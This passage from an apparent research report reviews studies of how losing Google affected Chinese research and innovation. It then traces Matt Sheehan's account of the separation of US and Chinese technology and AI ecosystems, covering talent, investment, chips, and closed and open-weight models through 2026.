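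Microsoft's record shows that accepting censorship did not guarantee a foreign company a secure place in China. It is weaker evidence of how Google would have fared, because Microsoft depended on selling software to state bodies, while Google earned its money from advertising. US export controls and improving Chinese software would also have hurt Microsoft under a friendlier Chinese government. If Google had stayed, it might have kept an audience like Bing's, or Android might have given it a much larger business.

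### Measuring the loss of Google

Most of the studies estimate how losing Google affected research by using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. Comparing the affected group only with its own past would not isolate the effect, because research output changes for many other reasons. Suppose one university loses Google and its output falls from 10 papers a year to 9, while output at a similar university that keeps Google rises from 8 to 10. The method subtracts the second university's gain of two from the first's change of minus one, giving an effect of minus three papers a year. This is correct only if output at both universities would otherwise have followed the same trend.

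In *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, Kong, Lin and colleagues compared Chinese companies that had cited foreign patents before Google's exit with those that had not. After the exit, the number and quality of the first group's patents fell relative to the second's. The declines were larger in industries dominated by foreign technology and in regions with additional local web filters.

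The online appendix to *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* reports a check that used 2012 as the date of the event and covered 4,146 yearly company records. In that check, patents fell by about 29 per cent and citations by about 38 per cent. (These figures are approximate because they are converted from logarithms of each count plus one.) Independent inventors' patents fell by only about 2 per cent after the exit. The appendix also illustrates why Baidu was a poor substitute. When the researchers searched for an American patent number, Google returned pages about the patent, while Baidu treated the number as a parcel tracking code on one attempt and as a sum of foreign currency on another.

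Both groups of companies were in mainland China, so both lost normal access to Google. The estimates therefore show how much more the companies that relied on foreign knowledge lost than the others did, not how much the average company lost. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as their dependence on export markets, although the researchers allowed for separate changes over time in each industry and province.

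Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the great firewall*, studied the complete block of Google in June 2014. Using patents filed in the United States, they matched inventors in China with others in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore who had worked on similar technologies. After the block, inventors in China drew less on ideas far from their own fields. The effect was weaker for those with many collaborators and stronger in technologies close to science. The economic value of their inventions fell by around 8 per cent, or $57,000, relative to the comparison group. Inventors in China could still open scientific databases directly, but Zheng and Wang argue that Google had helped them find and understand work they would not have known to look for.

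The largest estimates for individual researchers concern economists. Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information accessibility and knowledge creation*, compared the publications of 1,141 economists in mainland China with those of 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan, in English-language journals from 2007 to 2017. After 2010 the mainland economists' output fell by 28 per cent relative to the others, and citations to their work fell by 30 per cent, with credit for each paper divided among its authors. These declines amounted to about 0.08 of a paper and two citations a year for the average economist.

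Two further results fit the idea that access to information was the cause. Economists with foreign co-authors, who could hear about new work from them, lost only 20 per cent of their output. The quarter whose earlier papers were cited most lost nearly 40 per cent, perhaps because they depended most on the latest foreign research. But there was no measured effect on economists who had published in top journals before 2010. Hussinger and Palladini attribute this to slow reviewing at those journals, although the sample was also very small, at about 300 yearly records.

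### Was Google unreachable?

The company and economist studies both date mainland users' loss of Google search to 2010, about four years too early. Hussinger and Palladini quote Kong and colleagues, who write that China blocked Google's Hong Kong site and its search sites in other languages on 30 March 2010. But after that day's outage, Google said its search traffic in China was "back to normal", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google now blames China for search engine outage* (2010). Hussinger and Palladini themselves date the loss of access to 30 June, when Google was in fact replacing its automatic redirect with a link. The mistake is common, and Fortune (2016) also dates the block on search to 2010.

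Google search became worse in mainland China after the exit. Google's *Better search in mainland China* (2012) acknowledged that users there regularly lost their connection after certain queries. But Google was still the second most popular search service in China after its move to Hong Kong, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Google profile in China shrinking* (2011). The news agency AFP's *China blocks Google sites ahead of Tiananmen anniversary* (2014) described Google's overseas sites as accessible from the mainland between the exit and the 2014 block.

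GreatFire reported in *Google disrupted prior to Tiananmen Anniversary* that the 2014 block covered every national version of Google. In March of that year, Google had begun encrypting searches from China by default. Encryption hides search terms from the firewall, so the censors could no longer block only the forbidden queries. This may be why they blocked the whole service.

The 2010 studies therefore measure, at most, the effect of a less reliable Google that many users abandoned. This could have slowed researchers down, but it is hard to see why it would have reduced economists' output by more than a quarter. The timing is another reason for doubt. Hussinger and Palladini found a drop in the first year after the exit that then faded. If losing Google was the cause, the damage should have grown after the complete block in 2014, which falls within their study period. They attribute the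 sudden drop to delays in revising papers already under review, but concede that other changes in Chinese academic policy may have contributed.

The same problem affects other studies that rely on the 2010 date. *Panda Games* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2017) found that companies with foreign operations gave rosier reports after Google's exit, when investors had more trouble checking them. *Information accessibility and export quality* (Li, Ding and Jia, 2024) found that the quality of Chinese exports fell.

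Zheng and Wang's estimate is the most credible, because Google actually became unreachable on the date they used. It may still understate the total harm, since many inventors had probably stopped using Google before 2014. Some who still used it could get around the block. In a 2015 survey of 371 staff and students at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cited by Hussinger and Palladini, 26 per cent said they could regularly get past the firewall. Together, the studies make it likely that losing Google harmed people who needed foreign knowledge, but the figures of around 30 per cent are too uncertain to measure that harm.

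### Losses for users, gains for rivals

Chinese platforms could benefit from Google's absence even while Chinese researchers suffered from it. Engineers and economists work more slowly without a good search engine. But Google was also Baidu's competitor. Baidu could win Google's users and advertisers without matching Google's coverage of foreign science, and use the extra revenue to hire engineers and develop new products. Taneja and Wu thought the absence of foreign competition had "clearly contributed" to the success of China's versions of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube.

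Losing foreign products can push companies to innovate. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 US rule that restricted sales to China of goods with military uses. Chinese companies affected by the rule imported fewer of these goods, which gave them a reason to develop replacements, and they raised their research spending by 49 per cent and their patenting by 41 per cent. Google's exit gave Baidu and other search companies a similar opportunity, but a drug maker or an economist who had only used Google could not be expected to build a new search engine.

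National figures can hide losses of this kind. A research brief from Columbia Business School found that China's dependence on US technology peaked in 2008, before Google left, and that China has since been closing the gap with the United States in research spending and patents. Chinese inventors could contribute to the growth in patents and still produce less valuable work than they would have with Google. None of these studies weighs the platforms' gains against the researchers' losses, so the net cost to China remains unknown.

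## How has the episode been used to explain separate US and Chinese AI ecosystems?

A common account of Chinese AI begins with Google's exit. China kept out the strongest American platforms, its own companies grew in their absence, and those companies then had the money and engineers to build AI. AICGS (2018) gave the first half of this account in *Google 2.0 in China*, writing that Chinese technology companies "flourished with little foreign competition" after Google left. Matt Sheehan, an American analyst who had earlier reported from Beijing, developed a more careful version between 2017 and 2025. He saw the exit as part of a division between US and Chinese companies and their markets, which for years did not stop researchers, investors and ideas from moving between the two countries.

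### Divided markets, shared people

Sheehan made this argument in 2017 in *Silicon Valley's China Paradox*, published by MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's now-closed think tank on China. The paradox was that more people, money and ideas were moving between Silicon Valley and China than ever before, while the companies and the internet remained "starkly divided by national boundaries".

His main example was Li Zhifei. Li graduated from a Chinese university, earned a doctorate in computer science at Johns Hopkins and joined Google, where he applied machine learning to translation. After two years he returned to China and founded Mobvoi with Chinese and American venture capital. Mobvoi made a "Chinese Siri" and then an operating system for wearable devices, which filled a gap left by China's block on Google. In 2015 Google bought a minority stake, its first direct investment in a Chinese start-up.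 Mobvoi's app store then replaced Google's store for wearables, and Mobvoi later sold smartwatches in the United States.

Mobvoi gained from Google's absence and from the years Mobvoi's founder had spent at Google. One company is not enough evidence to tell which mattered more. The firewall kept Google's products from Chinese consumers, but it did not stop Google's methods from reaching China through a former employee.

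Factors other than censorship also divided the markets. Chinese companies faced far fewer legal obstacles in the United States than American companies did in China, yet Alibaba sold its American shopping site, 11 Main, a year after opening it, and Tencent's messaging app WeChat never became popular there.

Sheehan predicted that shutting Chinese companies out of the US market would not make Beijing open its own, because Chinese leaders would point to the American restrictions to justify theirs. That prediction has held up so far. He also thought Washington had only weak tools for controlling its own technology companies, and recommended "patient confidence" in American openness. That judgement soon looked wrong. In 2018 Congress expanded the government's power to review foreign investment, and from 2022 export controls limited which chips American companies could sell to China.

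### The exit in Sheehan's chronology

In a talk reported by the East-West Center (2018), Sheehan divided the relationship into four phases:

- "Dependence", from about 1994 to 2001, when people, money and ideas flowed only from the United States to China.
- "Copycat competition", from 2002 to 2014, when Chinese companies imitated American ones and sometimes beat them.
- "Segmentation and synergy", from 2014 to 2017, the years of the paradox.
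- A "technology cold war", which was just beginning.

Google's exit falls in the middle of Sheehan's second phase. He grouped Baidu's victory over Google with Alibaba's over eBay, though he noted that Google's story was more complicated. The sharper break in his scheme came in 2018, when the US government began to review more Chinese investment and restrict visas for Chinese graduate students in sensitive fields.

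He did use Google to show how the balance had changed. He said people had once asked whether China could thrive without Google, but now asked what Google was willing to do to get back in.

Sheehan took this further in a December 2018 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, in which he questioned whether a return was still Google's choice. In an extract published by the China Speakers Bureau, he explains how Google lost its leverage. Google.cn was the first Chinese search engine to tell users when results had been removed. "The Chinese government hated it," recalled Kaiser Kuo, a former head of international communications at Baidu, but officials did not order Google to remove the notice because China still depended on Silicon Valley for talent, funding and knowledge. In 2010 they refused to compromise, which Sheehan described as a bet that China's technology sector did not need Google search.

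This explanation is consistent with Beijing's later failure to approve Dragonfly. The idea of a bet is harder to support, because it implies that officials weighed the effect on Chinese technology, and their public statements were about obeying the law. China also blocked Facebook, Twitter and YouTube over several months and for different reasons, so the essay's claim that it blocked them "in one fell swoop" after the Xinjiang riots makes the policy look more deliberate than it was.

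### AI in *The Transpacific Experiment*

Sheehan's book *The Transpacific Experiment* (2019) covers students, Hollywood, green investment, property and local politics as well as technology. *People's Republic of California*, a review in China Books Review, praised the book's reporting, especially a chapter on a California mayor courting the Chinese electric vehicle maker BYD. But the reviewer was disappointed that Sheehan thought it too early to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of California's ties with China.

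Sheehan argued that asking which country "leads in AI" is useless because AI has too many applications, so the book compares the two countries on five inputs. It does not start that comparison from Google's exit.

To compare research talent, he looked at the roughly 1 per cent of submissions chosen for oral presentation at NeurIPS 2018, a leading AI conference. Of their authors, 60 per cent worked or studied at US institutions and 1 per cent at Chinese ones. When he counted the same authors by where they had taken their first degree, the US share fell to 29 per cent and the Chinese share rose to 9 per cent. The United States was gaining researchers through immigration while China was losing them.

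These percentages come from MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), which counted only 113 authors of oral papers, so the 1 per cent at Chinese institutions was about one person. The share of authors educated in China had been 15 per cent a year earlier. A larger count still supports the general pattern. MacroPolo (2019) estimated that about three-quarters of the 2,800 Chinese researchers accepted to NeurIPS over a decade worked outside China, and that about 1,700 had gone to the United States.

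Sheehan found no clear winner on data. Chinese companies had detailed data on a large and fairly uniform population at home, while American companies had data from users worldwide. US companies had "a near stranglehold" on advanced chips. American threats to cut off the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei had shown how much China depended on American chips and prompted it to invest in its own.

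Sheehan discussed both companies and government policy. China's 2017 national AI plan encouraged local officials to subsidise and buy AI products, and venture capitalists then invested too. But many of the resulting "AI startups" used hardly any AI, and Sheehan doubted that subsidies could produce the next breakthroughs.

Google's absence affected only some of these inputs. It left Chinese companies with more of the home market and its data, but it had little effect on where researchers chose to work or who made the best chips. According to the book's evidence, American and Chinese AI shared much of their talent even though their consumer products rarely competed.

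Sheehan also worried that if the two countries separated their technology further and raced to build machines as capable as people, they might build systems that nobody knows how to control. He asked whether the United States should wall off its scientists' breakthroughs from China, or whether a dialogue on AI safety would make both countries safer. He hoped that the students, researchers and entrepreneurs who moved between the countries could help. He did not answer these questions, and the book's talent figures are not enough to answer them, because researchers can move between the countries without their governments or employers sharing anything about safety.

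### Later versions of the story

In 2020 Sheehan charted American opinion of China in MacroPolo's *How Silicon Valley Views China Across Five Dimensions*. He based the charts on his own judgement, informed by hundreds of interviews and conversations. People in Silicon Valley saw China mainly as a copycat and a potential market in 2010, but by 2020 they saw it as a competitor, a source of ideas and a warning about surveillance. Their interest in China dipped between 2010 and 2013, partly because the blocks on American companies showed no sign of ending.

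This loss of interest may have contributed to the later separation of US and Chinese technology. Camacho and Sheehan (2025) write in *California x China* that around 2017, politicians in Washington were alarmed to discover how advanced Chinese technology had become and how closely Silicon Valley was involved with it. They concluded that these ties explained China's progress and began cutting them. If this account is right, Google's exit contributed indirectly, by giving Americans less reason to pay attention to China.

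In the boldest version of the exit story, Camacho and Sheehan also write that the Communist Party had banned Google, Facebook and Twitter by 2010, that some American companies expected the party to give in, and that it "held the line, and it paid off". Facebook and Twitter were blocked by then, but Google had chosen to stop censoring, and most mainland users could still reach its search engine until 2014. By treating the three companies alike, Camacho and Sheehan attribute Google's decision to Beijing.

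The claim that the policy succeeded is plausible for consumer internet companies, which kept a huge market largely to themselves, but weaker for AI. Camacho and Sheehan themselves note that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had competed with American companies for years before the bans, sometimes successfully, and that US-owned laboratories in China produced some of the most cited AI research of the period. American companies therefore helped Chinese AI grow, even as the policy protected it from their competition.

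### The links in 2010, 2017 and 2026

Sheehan's distinction between markets and the flows beneath them is still useful, but the pattern he described in 2017 has changed.

| Layer | 2010 | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer services | China filters Google search and blocks Facebook, Twitter and YouTube | China also blocks Google search; Google releases a translation app | Google has withdrawn the translation service; OpenAI bars mainland users |
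| Talent | Many leading Chinese researchers move to the United States | Researchers move in both directions | Most of those established in the United States stay, but more new researchers remain in China |
| Investment | American funds back Chinese start-ups | Record flows in both directions | US rules restrict both directions |
| Chips | US companies sell to China, with limits on military uses | China depends on US suppliers | The United States bars sales of the most advanced chips |
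| Closed AI models | Not yet a market | Not yet a market | Some US companies sell to Chinese groups' units outside the mainland |
| Open-weight models | Not yet important | Not yet important | Developers in each country build on the other's models |

Consumer services have moved further apart. Google closed its translation service in mainland China in 2022, blaming low usage, although the site and app had received 53.5 million visits that August, according to Fortune (2022). The main exception has been TikTok, a Chinese product, in the United States. In 2018 Sheehan said Chinese companies knew they could not win a significant share of the American market, but by 2025 he and Camacho were describing TikTok as more dominant there than ever.

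Many AI researchers who studied in China have stayed in the United States. In a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and a co-author followed up on a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, including 100 who had studied in China and worked in the United States. Six years later, 87 of those 100 were still at US universities or companies, according to Ben's Bites' *CEIP study*.

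Meanwhile, China has begun to keep far more of the researchers it trains. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reported that the share of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees who remained in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, from roughly a third to 68 per cent. These figures are compatible with the Carnegie result because the 100 researchers had already built careers in the United States, while the wider group includes many people just starting out.

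China's institutions have gained accordingly. Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation among authors at NeurIPS 2025, ahead of Google, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. At ICLR, another leading conference, mainland China accounted for about 44 per cent of the top 50 institutions' contribution in 2026, the South China Morning Post reported. Neither result is directly comparable with the 1 per cent in Sheehan's book, which counted only authors of the most selective papers, but the change is too large to attribute to the choice of measure.

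**Investment** has shrunk the most of the flows Sheehan described. After the 2018 law, many leading Chinese venture capital firms closed their US offices or cut back sharply. American funds also withdrew from China, well before formal US limits on their investments took effect in early 2025. Beijing has also intervened, ordering the reversal of a sale of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, according to the Executive Brief's *Singapore courts OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic*.

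Washington has pushed hardest on **chips**. Since 2022, it has barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. In a late 2025 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, Sheehan said that smuggling and other gaps weakened these controls, but that the controls still left China with much less computing power.

**Closed models**, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, are a less complete barrier. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups* reported that both companies confirmed in July 2026 that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the company that had replaced Google in Chinese search. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having links to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal because US rules restricted certain advanced models and did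 not generally ban AI software sales to Chinese companies.

The American companies restrict Chinese access to different degrees. OpenAI blocks direct use from mainland China but told the Financial Times that "we don't think nationality alone should decide access", according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026). Anthropic bars Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries. It has accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with its model Claude. The suspected purpose is distillation, in which a developer trains a competing model on another model's answers. Alibaba did not comment.

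Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have created a link between the two ecosystems that barely existed in 2017. Camacho and Sheehan cite one Silicon Valley investor's guess that most American start-ups building on such models use Chinese ones. Chinese models have clearly spread abroad, including to Southeast Asia, one of the places where Sheehan in 2018 had expected the two countries' companies to compete. Singapore's SEA-LION project replaced Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen as the basis of its model, according to *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026).

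### Why search is a poor model for AI

In 2010 the Chinese government controlled what its citizens could read, and Google was still willing to serve them from Hong Kong. Much of the separation in AI, by contrast, exists because Washington or American developers refuse to supply chips and models that Chinese companies want. Censorship therefore doesn't explain the main barrier to Chinese AI laboratories. It still helps explain the separation in consumer services, because an American chatbot would have to satisfy China's censors even if Washington lifted all its controls.

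The two governments also have less control over an open-weight model than China had over Google. Every Google search had to travel to Google's servers and back, so China's firewall could interrupt it. A company that has downloaded a model can run it on its own computers, and neither the developer nor a government can easily withdraw it, though export controls can stop the next release.

The closest parallel to Google's exit is in chips, where US export controls have protected Chinese chipmakers from competition much as the firewall protected Baidu. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that the company had "largely conceded" China, according to Asia Tech Review's *Singapore lands OpenAI, Google and Nvidia*. By then, Alibaba's chip unit had delivered 560,000 of its Zhenwu processors to more than 400 customers.

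But Baidu already had a popular search engine when Google left, and most Chinese users lost little by switching to it. Chinese AI laboratories have no equally good substitute for Nvidia. Alibaba's newest chip still has less memory and bandwidth than its Western competitors, and the ban on manufacturing equipment makes catching up harder. In the podcast, Sheehan reasoned that a government with so few chips would be unlikely to tell local officials to use AI in factories and hospitals if it meant to concentrate its computing power on one attempt to build the most powerful system.
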